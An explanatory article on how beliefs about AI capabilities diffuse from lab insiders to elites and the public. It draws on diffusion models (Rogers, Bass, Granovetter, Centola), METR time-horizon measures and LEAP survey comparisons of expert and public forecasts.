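# How beliefs about AI capabilities spread from insiders to elites to the public

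## What does it mean for a belief about AI to spread?

People disagree about what artificial intelligence can do, and part of the disagreement corresponds to how much direct access they have to it. Those who build the most advanced systems see them before release. Officials and journalists often have to rely on what others tell them, and most of the world's population has hardly used the technology. How beliefs spread between these groups is a question about public opinion, but it also matters for government because legislators are unlikely to make rules for an ability they don't think exists.

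By late 2026, there was a large gap between what AI could do inside companies and what the public saw. In September OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An internal model produced the result, as the mathematician Guillen (2026) noted in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, so the public could not try the model. Davenport (2026) reported in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that around the same time OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, to work on a single mathematical problem. Meanwhile, people on social media could watch ChatGPT's free voice mode wrongly answer whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

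The car-wash example comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works for its rival Anthropic. In an October post, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 covered in *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, Karpathy grouped the world's population by how much of AI they have seen. He estimated that about six billion people have barely used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. One to two billion use free versions now and then, some 20 million work with the best commercial models, and perhaps 5,000 have access to the laboratories' strongest internal systems. The news portal 凤凰网 pointed out in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026) that these are Karpathy's own rough guesses, and compared them with a Microsoft estimate that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. That comes to about a billion people, which fits the lower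 end of Karpathy's range.

### Insiders, experts, elites and the public

Insiders build frontier AI or have early or privileged access to it. They include lab staff and some outside evaluators, such as those at METR, a nonprofit that measures what new models can do. Experts study AI or its effects professionally, with or without inside access. Elites, such as legislators, senior officials, executives and prominent journalists, hold positions that give their beliefs unusual influence over decisions or debate. The public is everyone else.

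One person can fit several of these descriptions. The head of an AI company is both an insider and a member of the elite. Karpathy was an expert and heavy user outside the frontier laboratories in the months before May 2026, then became an insider when he joined Anthropic.

Surveys usually sample experts rather than insiders, because experts are easier to find. When the Pew Research Center surveyed "AI experts" in 2024, it took people in the United States who had written for or presented at AI-related conferences and who said their work concerned AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A legal scholar with one conference paper could qualify, but not a programmer who ran agents all day and had never written for or presented at such a conference. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is similarly mixed, with forecasts from over 330 computer scientists, industry experts,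 economists and policy specialists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Of the 76 industry members in its early rounds, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. An economist on the panel may know a great deal about how past technologies changed employment but have seen less of current AI than a programmer outside it who subscribes to the best model.

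So the gap between "experts" and "the public" in a survey is a poor measure of the gap between insiders and everyone else. If insiders have a higher opinion of AI than experts in general do, the survey underestimates that gap. Executives complicate the comparison further. According to Karpathy, many of them know AI mostly secondhand because they spend their working time dealing with people. Someone who decides how a large company uses AI may have no more direct experience of it than a casual user.

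### Four things that polls run together

A capability belief is a belief about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by a given date. An expectation about effects is a belief about how those capabilities will affect jobs, schools or elections. Concern is worry about those effects. Salience is how much AI matters to someone compared with other issues, such as rent or hospital waiting times. One of these often changes without the others, but commentators commonly treat any such change as a shift in overall opinion on AI.

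A call-centre worker who finds chatbots clumsy and expects them to stay that way may still fear AI a good deal, because her employer could replace her with something worse and cheaper. Her capability belief is low, but her concern is high. If the issue has never influenced her vote, its salience for her is also low.

People can also agree completely on what AI can do and disagree about whether to welcome it. Guillen argues that mathematicians should greet a novel idea from a language model with communal pride, but grants that many colleagues would regard AI answers to the great open problems as a nightmare. Axios' *The three realities of AI* describes a similar split outside mathematics. "Doubters" still think of AI as a glitchy chatbot, "power users" run agents around the clock, and "resisters" understand the technology, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. A poll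 that asked only whether people liked AI would group many resisters with doubters, even though they disagree about what it can do.

Large surveys also find mixed feelings about AI. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025, and Stanford HAI reports that 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, while 52% agreed that such products make them nervous. Those shares add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents agreed with both statements, and the true overlap is probably much larger. Neither statement is about AI's capabilities, and neither is Pew's finding that 47% of American adults had heard "a lot" about AI in 2025, up from 26% in 2022. People who hear more about AI may think better of it, think worse of it, or not care.

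A belief about AI capabilities spreads from one group to another when people in the second group come to hold it partly because of the first group. If the two groups reached the same belief separately, such as by each trying the same product, it did not spread between them. A group's perception lag is the time between AI gaining an ability and the group coming to believe that AI has it.

### How far should one piece of evidence move someone?

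Changing a belief in response to evidence is called updating, and Bayes' rule gives a standard for it. In terms of odds, the rule is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI agent can reliably do a day of a skilled programmer's work, and Ben thinks there is a 5% chance. They watch the same demonstration, in which an agent does such a job. They agree that the demonstration had an 80% chance of going this well if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, since the company might have picked a lucky run. The evidence therefore multiplies each person's odds by four. Ana's odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%, and Ben's rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17%.

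Neither Ana nor Ben has made a mistake, and they gave the evidence the same weight, yet the gap between them has grown from 45 percentage points to 63. A pollster who asked for a yes or a no would record no change in Ben. He would need three independent demonstrations of this quality to reach 77%, roughly where Ana stands after one. Different starting beliefs can therefore cause some perception lag even among people who are all reasoning well.

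Trust in the source matters as much as the starting estimate. If Ben suspects that companies stage these demonstrations, he might put the chance of a successful one at 60% even if the claim is false. The same demonstration would then raise his estimate from 5% to between 6% and 7%. More videos from the same company would barely change it, but he might revise it a lot after an hour of using the agent on his own code.

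### Ways to measure a capability belief

The most direct way to measure what people believe about AI capabilities is to ask a factual question, such as whether any AI system now on sale can do a particular task. The question has a right answer when it is asked, so a researcher can count how many people get it right. But the answer goes out of date within months, some people guess, and "can do" doesn't specify how reliable the system must be. A system that succeeds half the time can do the task but may be too unreliable to be useful. A person may also know one famous result from the news without understanding what it implies about the rest of the technology.

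A dated forecast gives the probability of some event by a deadline. LEAP uses these because, according to its organisers, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), earlier surveys gathered opinions without properly quantifying them. One LEAP question was about when AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar reward. Events can prove forecasts wrong, which makes them useful, but many forecasts depend on more than capability. The future share of taxi rides in driverless cars, for example, depends on regulators and prices as well as on how well the cars drive. A single answer can also mislead about a person's general view. The American public expected slower progress than experts did on most capability questions where the two groups differed, but Stanford HAI notes that the public gave AI better odds on the Millennium problem.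 This may be because people who don't know how hard such a problem is see less reason to doubt that AI could help solve it.

Another type of survey question asks whether people agree with a statement. A typical example from Ipsos is that products using AI "will profoundly change my daily life in the next 3–5 years". This type of question is cheap, and pollsters can repeat it every year in thirty countries, but it is a weak measure of beliefs about AI capabilities. Somebody might agree because they expect brilliant AI, or because they expect their bank to make them use a bad chatbot. Respondents also decide for themselves what "profoundly" means, some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, and no later event could prove the answer wrong.

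With any of these methods, a change in the average is hard to interpret if different people answered each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and suggests that questioning the same panel repeatedly may help to separate real updating from noise. LEAP is such a panel, and it includes 60 superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, as well as experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups expected a larger impact from AI in April and May 2026 than they had in the summer of 2025. This is about as clear a case of updating as the field offers, but impact depends on use as well as capabilities. The panelists may have come to think that the systems were more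 capable, or that people would put them to use more quickly.

### Time horizon

Nobody can say how far a belief trails capability without some measure of capability. The most widely discussed one is METR's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and records their times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified notation,

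p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *β* is how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR reads an 80% horizon off the same curve, and it is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* relays figures from a METR report of May 2026, which put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and about an hour and a half for 80%. On those numbers an agent that manages half of the 12-hour tasks still fails one time in five on tasks of ninety minutes. The range of uncertainty around the 12 hours ran from 5 to 61. METR judged that the companies' internal models probably had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more, which is where its current set of tasks stops giving reliable measurements.

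A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 12 hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest. The tasks are also tidy, self-contained and mostly about software. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a screen, at 40 to 100 times shorter.

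The trend is more certain than any single estimate. METR estimated that, over the long run, the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every six to seven months. Someone who formed an accurate impression of AI's ability at these tasks and then ignored the subject for a year would underestimate it by a factor of three or four.

### The simple account and its rivals

In the simplest account, beliefs about AI capabilities spread from insiders to elites to the public. Insiders learn first because they see the systems first. Elites learn next because insiders brief them, give interviews and sell them products. The public learns last, from the news and from what prominent people say. If this account is right, beliefs should change in that order, and the later groups should move towards the views the earlier groups already hold.

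The public might instead learn directly, by using the products, without elites being persuaded first. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) describes how a blogger who works on mathematics went from regarding language models as "toys" in 2024 to being astonished by them in early 2026, mainly because of what they did for the work. This blogger is far from a typical user. But if this is the usual route, beliefs should follow people's own use and the release of better products, and an enthusiastic student could recognize what AI can do well before a minister does.

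The groups may also differ for good reasons. Karpathy has non-technical friends who say that AI isn't much help in their work, and according to 凤凰网 he fully understands why they think so. METR's time horizons vary so much between kinds of task that a programmer and an office manager could each be right about the AI they use. No amount of briefing would then resolve their disagreement, and it would be wrong to say that the manager's view lags behind the programmer's.

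Insiders may also be mistaken. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) compared three predictions. Karpathy expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board, to take ten years. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected AI to surpass any human in any specialty by 2030, and Elon Musk expected general intelligence in 2025 or 2026. All three knew the technology well, but they could not all be right. Karpathy also thought at the time that useful agents might need another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and by March 2026 he had more or less stopped writing code by hand. Mollick (2026), who teaches managers and writes about AI for a wide audience, made a similar admission in *The Dot and the Swarm*. He had expected that people would need to organise groups of agents carefully, much as they build a company, but found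 that the agents could learn to organise the work themselves.

Karpathy and Mollick both expected too little of AI, so being close to the technology doesn't always lead people to exaggerate. But two cases can't show which way insiders usually err. If they mostly exaggerate, their forecasts should move towards those of outsiders as the deadlines pass. Insiders would then be learning from outsiders, the reverse of the simple account.

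## What do models of diffusion predict?

Sociologists and marketing researchers have studied how new things spread through a population since at least the 1940s, when Ryan and Gross asked Iowa farmers how they had adopted hybrid seed corn. Later researchers built models that can turn "insiders first, then elites, then the public" into a testable claim about timing. Most of these models describe products and behaviours, so they need some adjustment to apply to beliefs.

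### Rogers and the five traits

The standard account comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983) drew on more than 3,000 publications. It defines diffusion as the process by which an innovation passes through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. An innovation is any idea, practice or object that seems new to the person who meets it. The belief that AI can do a certain kind of work is therefore an innovation to people who have just encountered it, even if insiders have held it for a year.

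Rogers divides an individual's decision into five stages. In the knowledge stage, a person learns that the innovation exists and roughly how it works. In the persuasion stage they form an attitude towards it, and in the decision stage they accept or reject it. They put it to use in the implementation stage, and in the confirmation stage they look for reassurance and may change their mind. For example, a hospital manager who reads that AI can summarise patient notes might find this plausible, agree to rely on it in one ward, watch the results for a month, and then keep going or stop. She could also stay at the first stage for years. Pew's question about how much people had heard about AI concerns only that stage.

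According to Rogers, mass media are good at making people aware of something new, but most people then judge it by what others like themselves say about it, and few consult scientific studies. A benchmark result may therefore reach many people but persuade few of them until a colleague describes using an AI agent successfully.

Rogers also sorts people by when they adopt and describes the typical member of each category. By convention, the first 2.5% are innovators (venturesome), the next 13.5% early adopters (respectable), the next 34% the early majority (deliberate), the next 34% the late majority (skeptical), and the last 16% laggards (traditional). These labels are handy but explain less than they seem to, because the categories are defined by date of adoption. Calling someone a laggard about AI means only that they came to the belief late. They may have been stubborn, had no access to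 a good model, or done work that AI was bad at until recently.

The five traits that speed adoption are more useful here because they help explain why some beliefs about AI spread faster than others. For example, they can help us compare the belief that AI can write a decent cover letter with the belief that an AI agent can do a day of a skilled programmer's work.

Relative advantage is how much better an innovation seems than what it replaces. A belief's advantage is what a person can do with it. A job-seeker who learns that AI writes good cover letters can save an evening of work. An accurate view of AI agents is very useful to someone who runs a software company, but a retired teacher gains almost nothing from it and so has little reason to check whether claims about agents are true.

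Compatibility is how well the innovation fits a person's values, needs and past experience. Rogers opens the book with a failed campaign to persuade villagers in Los Molinos, Peru, to boil their drinking water. Local custom linked boiled water with illness, so healthy people had a reason not to drink it. Someone who spent 2023 correcting a chatbot's invented references has a similar obstacle to believing that AI agents are capable. A programmer whose income depends on that belief being false has a different obstacle.

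Complex claims spread more slowly. "AI can write a letter" needs no explanation, but a claim about agents includes a success rate, a kind of task and a set of tools, and METR's 50% time horizon takes a paragraph to define.

Trialability is how easily people can experiment with an innovation on a small scale. Every Iowa farmer in Ryan and Gross's study tried hybrid corn on part of their land before planting it everywhere. Anybody with a phone can test the claim about letters in a minute. Testing the claim about agents requires access to a good agent, a real programming job to give it, and enough skill to judge the result. Few people have all three.

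The last trait is observability, or how easily others can see the results. Rogers reports that the typical Californian with solar panels in 1979 had shown them to about six people. AI's work is harder to see, since a letter written with its help looks like any other letter, and readers who don't know AI was involved won't change their minds about AI because of it. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) relied on an indirect sign, the growing use of dashes, to track AI's possible influence on medical preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

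The belief about letters should spread faster than the belief about agents, based on all five traits. But the belief about agents matters more to policy, and someone who holds only the belief about letters may well think they are up to date.

### The Bass model

Rogers's traits give an order but no dates. The marketing scholar Frank Bass supplied a formula in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven products. Researchers took it up widely, and by 1990 Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, could gather 213 applications of diffusion models. The formula is

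dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here *F* is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time *t*. The left-hand side, dF/dt, is how fast that share is growing, and 1 − *F* is the share still to adopt. The coefficient *p* is the rate at which those people adopt for reasons that don't depend on earlier adopters, such as advertising or their own curiosity. The coefficient *q* measures how strongly existing adopters influence the rest. Multiplying *q* by *F* makes their total influence grow as more people adopt.

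Averages for past products are about *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38 a year. At launch *F* is zero, so only *p* matters, and adoption proceeds at 3% of the market a year. It reaches 10% after about two and a quarter years, by which time the speed has doubled to 6% a year. The fastest growth comes at

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(12.67) / 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

By then 46% have adopted, and another 11% of the market is joining each year. About 85% of the pressure on the remaining people to adopt now comes from *qF*, the influence of existing adopters. After that, growth slows because fewer people are left to persuade. The share passes one half at 6.6 years and 90% at 11.8 years, following an S-shaped curve. If adopters had no influence on others (*q* = 0), it would take 23 years to reach one half.

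Slow starts are therefore normal under this model. With these numbers, adoption stays under 10% of the market for the first two years. Most people have yet to feel much pressure either way during that time, though an observer might conclude that they had rejected the product. Rogers puts the usual take-off between 10% and 25% adoption, when conversations between acquaintances begin to drive further adoption.

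### Three groups in a chain

The standard Bass model treats everyone as equally exposed to news and equally open to influence. The simple account of AI beliefs needs separate groups, with the earlier ones influencing the later. *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators* (Van den Bulte and Joshi, 2005) models two such groups. Influentials keep up with new developments and follow the Bass model, unaffected by imitators. Imitators respond only to other people's adoption, and a weight *w* sets how much influentials sway them relative to fellow imitators. Across 33 data sets, the two-group model fitted better than the standard one.

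Adding a third group gives a chain from insiders to elites to the public:

insiders: dF₁/dt = (p + qF₁)(1 − F₁)

elites: dF₂/dt = q[wF₁ + (1 − w)F₂](1 − F₂)

public: dF₃/dt = q[wF₂ + (1 − w)F₃](1 − F₃)

The illustration below keeps the values of *p* and *q* from consumer products and tries two invented values of *w*, so its results are not estimates. With *w* = 1, elites attend only to insiders and the public attends only to elites. With *w* = 0.1, elites and the public each give nine-tenths of their attention to members of their own group.

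| Years until half the group is convinced | w = 1 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Elites | 7.5 | 11.4 |
| Public | 8.5 | 15.5 |

The public trails insiders by two years in the first case and by about nine in the second. People are equally easy to influence in both cases, and the difference comes from whom they listen to. In the second case, people listen mainly to their own group, which starts with no believers, so they have to wait until it has some. When half the insiders are convinced, 39% of elites and 27% of the public are already convinced in the first case, compared with about 10% and 1% in the second.

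The absolute numbers deserve little weight, since news about AI spreads faster than refrigerator ownership did. If *p* and *q* were five times as large, every period in the table would be one-fifth as long, and the nine-year delay would become about 21 months. METR's time horizon would still double about three times in that period.

Both versions give the public no *p* of its own, so nobody in it can learn anything by trying a chatbot at home. Even a small *p* would shorten the delay, and a large one would make the chain mostly irrelevant. The rival account, in which people learn from using the products, implies that the public's *p* is large.

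Van den Bulte and Joshi also found that new adoptions in a two-group population can fall for a while before rising again. This happens when most of the influentials have adopted but the imitators have barely begun, and it can happen even if the product hasn't changed or disappointed anyone. A lull in enthusiasm for AI could have this cause, though it could equally mean that people tried AI and were unimpressed.

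### Thresholds

In the Bass model, each new adopter raises the pressure on everyone else by the same small amount. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter starts from the observation that people have different thresholds. He defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must do something before that person will do it too.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot. Each person will join once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join, because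 everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters.

The two crowds are almost identical, and a survey of attitudes would barely distinguish them. Granovetter points out that a newspaper would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker. In general, if a share *r* of the crowd has joined by one moment, the share at the next moment is the proportion of people whose thresholds are at or below *r*. The process stops when the two shares are equal, and a gap in the thresholds can stop it very early.

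Granovetter lists rumours among the applications of his threshold model. Some people repeat a story after hearing it once, while others want to hear it from several people first. Officials may differ in the same way over whether to say publicly that AI could soon do much of their department's work. Suppose a hundred officials privately believe this, and each would say so after one colleague had, but nobody is willing to go first. They would all stay silent, and nobody could tell from the public record that they agreed.

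This fragility depends on how strictly people follow their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with a little randomness, so that people sometimes act slightly before their threshold is met or hold back after it is. In one of their settings, the average chance of such an error is about 3%, but it is much higher for people close to their thresholds. In Granovetter's stalled crowd, each of the two people waiting for a second rioter would have about a 45% chance of joining at the next step anyway. They found that a little randomness made the outcome less dependent on any one person, and that randomness could also start a cascade in a group with no natural instigator.

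So single gaps probably matter less in real populations than in the example. But a group's visible behaviour can still be a poor guide to what its members think. This warning applies more strongly to public statements about AI than to private beliefs, because a person who speaks up alone risks looking foolish but can change their mind in private without that risk.

Agreement can also be misleading as evidence. A person who waits until ten colleagues believe something may assume that all ten have checked it, but if nine of them copied the first, only one has. Under Bayes' rule, independent judgements would add up, but copies add hardly any weight. A false belief about AI can therefore spread from people with low thresholds to people with high ones as easily as a true belief can.

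### Complex contagion

A person can catch a cold from one contact. The sociologist Damon Centola calls this simple contagion and contrasts it with complex contagion, in which people usually need contact with several sources before they adopt something. A simple contagion spreads fastest through long ties, which link people whose friends don't know each other, because each tie carries it to a new group. A complex contagion may die out along such ties because nobody at the far end hears it from a second person. It spreads better in clusters, where a person's friends also know each other, because people there hear the same message from several friends.

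In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested which kind of network spreads a behaviour better. Centola recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies". The behaviour was registering for an online health forum that nobody outside the experiment knew about or could access, so no advertising or outside gossip could interfere. Whenever a participant registered, their buddies received an email inviting them to do the same.

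Centola randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of network. In one, buddies tended to share buddies. In the other, Centola had rewired the links at random, which removed most of this overlap but left everyone with the same number of buddies. Each of the six trials used one network of each kind, started from one randomly chosen point and ran for three weeks. The networks held 98, 128 or 144 people, with six or eight buddies each.

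On average, the behaviour reached 53.77% of people in the clustered networks and 38.26% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second message than after one, and a third message increased the likelihood by a smaller amount. Repetition also seemed to affect commitment. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one message came back to the forum, compared with more than 30% of those who had received two messages and 40% of those who had received three.

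The random assignment makes this strong evidence about network structure, because the people in the two conditions differed only by chance. It is weaker evidence about beliefs, because registering for a website takes very little effort, and the buddies were strangers who couldn't talk to each other or explain what they liked about the forum. Centola expects more demanding behaviours to need more reinforcement, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Centola also treats information as a simple contagion.

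Beliefs about AI might be of either kind. Someone can learn from one headline that an AI system proved a famous theorem. But before people conclude that AI will soon be able to do much of their own job, and plan around it, they may want to hear it from several colleagues they trust. If so, news of the proof should spread faster than the conclusion about jobs. That conclusion would spread widely inside AI companies, where colleagues are often friends and hear it from each other every day, but it would spread slowly to people outside. A civil servant with one friend at an AI company hears a surprising claim from one enthusiastic person, and ten more emails from that friend would be less convincing than hearing it from ten people.

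### Do the curves fit AI?

ChatGPT's growth looks like an adoption curve. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion, though this is a company-wide total and may include users of its other products. The number of users rose eightfold in about two years and then by half in the next year, but the number added per year stayed at roughly 350 to 400 million, as expected near the steepest part of an S-curve.

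This is weak support for the model, because an S-curve has three unknowns (its ceiling, speed and midpoint) and can be made to fit nearly any three data points. If the first figure dates from November 2023, a plain logistic curve, which is the Bass model with *p* set to zero, passes through all three points and levels off at about 1.4 billion. There is little reason to trust that ceiling. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* finds errors in Bass-type estimates large enough to make long-term forecasts "problematic". *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) also points out that new AI capabilities keep raising the ceiling, which the curve assumes is fixed. Its alternative for companies is three overlapping curves, one each for older machine learning, generative and agentic AI, and autonomous systems. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman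 and Bertolotti, 2026) lets a technology's ceiling rise as related technologies develop, and finds that chaotic booms and busts could follow if either investment or the diffusion between technologies is too high.

Other measures of AI use fit an S-curve less neatly than ChatGPT's user numbers do. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to McKinsey surveys from 2017 to 2025 on whether companies had adopted AI. The curve explained 70% of the variation, which is low for a simple upward trend, and the paper concludes that adoption did not follow a clean S-curve. This is partly because "AI" in 2017 mostly meant analytics and prediction software, so the surveys track the adoption of two different things under one name.

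The medical preprints give a longer and more detailed record. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* found that the share of preprints with its marker of AI use, em dashes, stayed around 4% for three quarters after ChatGPT's release, doubled during 2024 and reached 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. The Bass model predicts a slow start followed by rapid growth, but the software also improved a lot over those years, and the researchers think both diffusion and better software contributed. The share was 20.9% in early 2026, which could mean that use has levelled off or that scientists have learned to delete the dashes.

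Roman and Bertolotti note that few quantitative models of AI's diffusion exist. They list a Bass model of American AI patents, an epidemic-style model of over 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and a study of one American university where AI adoption outpaced classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) modelled individuals' use of ChatGPT and found that splitting people into two types fitted the data much better than treating them all alike, while adding more types helped little. This gives some support to models with separate groups, but it doesn't show that one type influenced the other.

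None of these studies measured what anyone believed about AI. Even an S-curve in those beliefs wouldn't show that people had persuaded one another. Suppose everyone makes up their own mind by trying the latest chatbot once a month. A few are easily impressed, most need a fairly good model, and some need an excellent one. As the models steadily improve, the share of people convinced will follow an S-curve without any social influence. Van den Bulte and Joshi acknowledge that this problem affects aggregate data of any kind. To distinguish social influence from independent judgment, a researcher would have to know who talked to whom, follow the same individuals over time, or run an experiment like Centola's.

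### Adopting a tool and adopting a belief

The number of ChatGPT users is an unreliable measure of how many people understand what AI can do, because people can use a tool without forming an accurate belief about it. An office worker whose employer requires her to use a chatbot for meeting notes counts as a weekly user and may think it good for nothing else. Others, such as Axios's well-informed "resisters", understand AI but don't use it.

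Adoption of a tool is also easier to count than adoption of a belief. Companies log their users, but Rogers noted that researchers struggle to observe who has adopted an innovation that consists almost entirely of information, such as a political philosophy or a rumour. Even tool adoption needs a careful definition. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) counts a household as an adopter if it has ever used ChatGPT, because people who stop visiting ChatGPT's website may have moved to the phone app or to a competitor. A similar rule for beliefs would count everyone who had ever been impressed by AI, including those who later decided they had been fooled.

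Beliefs also change as people pass them on, which Rogers calls re-invention. He overlooked this at first. When an Iowa farmer described at length the unusual ways he used a weed spray in 1954, Rogers recorded him only as an adopter. A researcher at METR may believe that an agent succeeds half the time on well-specified 12-hour software tasks. By the time this reaches a dinner party, it may have become "AI can do half of a programmer's job", a different claim that the evidence doesn't support.

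The most important difference is that beliefs about AI expire. A household that buys a refrigerator has a refrigerator, and in the Bass model *F* never falls. Somebody who formed an accurate view of AI in 2024 and then stopped paying attention has an inaccurate one now, without having changed their mind about anything. A small addition to the formula shows how much this could matter:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − δF

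Here *F* is the share of people whose belief is up to date, and *δ* is the rate at which up-to-date beliefs become outdated. This is also only an illustration, again with *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38. If an accurate belief lasts five years on average, so that *δ* is 0.2, the share settles at 54%. If it lasts two years, the share settles at 15%. In a population that had fully caught up, the share would start falling towards those same levels as soon as the technology advanced, even if nobody became less attentive or less willing to listen.

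## How far apart are experts and the public on what AI can do?

Researchers have to ask two groups the same questions at the same time to find out whether one group's beliefs trail the other's. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that it has surveyed about once a month since June 2025. On most questions, the public expects slower progress than experts do. The gap is small for the next year or two but large for the 2030s. Few of the forecasts can be checked yet, but most of the early results suggest that both groups expected too little progress.

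### Who answers the questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that had 339 experts at its launch: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The organizers looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as much-cited professors and staff at think tanks like Brookings and RAND. About 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters also took part.

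Most of the public participants had already taken part in the institute's earlier projects, some of which took several weeks. The median participant spent 29 minutes on each monthly survey, for which they were paid $8. The researchers weighted the public's answers to match the country by age, sex, race, income, education and party, but this can't correct for having too many people who enjoy forecasting. People who take these surveys every month probably know more about AI than their neighbours, so LEAP probably understates the gap between experts and the public.

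The questionnaire may also narrow the gap, because respondents read about AI's current performance before forecasting its progress. One question concerned FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. Respondents read that the best AI system had solved 19% of them, then predicted future scores. Someone who had never heard of FrontierMath therefore started from the same figure as a computer science professor. LEAP can show how people expect AI to develop once they know its current state, but not how many knew it beforehand.

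### Counting the disagreements

Murphy and colleagues compared experts with the public on 14 questions where one direction clearly meant more AI progress. Most questions covered several dates, and many asked for a low, a middle and a high estimate, for a total of 68 forecasts. For each forecast, the researchers ran a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks everyone's answers together and calculates how often chance alone would separate the groups by that much. If the result was at least 5%, they counted the groups as indistinguishable. Otherwise, they recorded which group expected more progress.

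The public expected less progress than experts on 48 of the 68 forecasts (71%) and more on 14 (21%). The two groups were indistinguishable on the other 6 (9%). Excluding those 6, the public expected less progress on 77% of the forecasts.

This tally treats a tiny difference the same as a huge one, and with over a thousand members of the public, tiny differences can pass the test. To measure size, the researchers used a statistic called Cliff's delta, which pairs every expert with every member of the public:

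δ = (pairs where the expert's forecast is higher − pairs where the public member's is higher) ÷ all pairs

Suppose three experts expect driverless cars to provide 10%, 20% and 40% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, and three members of the public expect 5%, 12% and 29%. These numbers are each group's actual lower quartile, median and upper quartile. The expert's forecast is higher in six of the nine possible pairs and the public's is higher in three, so δ is (6 − 3)/9, or 0.33. Across all respondents, δ for this question was 0.26.

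Across all the forecasts, δ was 0.16. If we paired experts and members of the public at random and there were no ties, the expert would expect more progress in 58% of pairs, only slightly more than the 50% expected if the two groups had the same views. The public expects slower progress on average, but many experts are cautious and many laypeople expect a lot of progress.

Some questions also count more than others in the tally. The question about drugs discovered with AI produced nine of the 68 forecasts, including four of the 14 forecasts on which the public expected more progress. By a strict definition, only about five of the 14 questions concern capabilities. The rest cover topics such as investment, electricity consumption and how many people use AI for companionship, which depend on more than capability.

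| Median forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by end of 2025 | 31% | 27% |
| Best FrontierMath score by end of 2027 | 55% | 38% |
| Best FrontierMath score by end of 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
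| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% |

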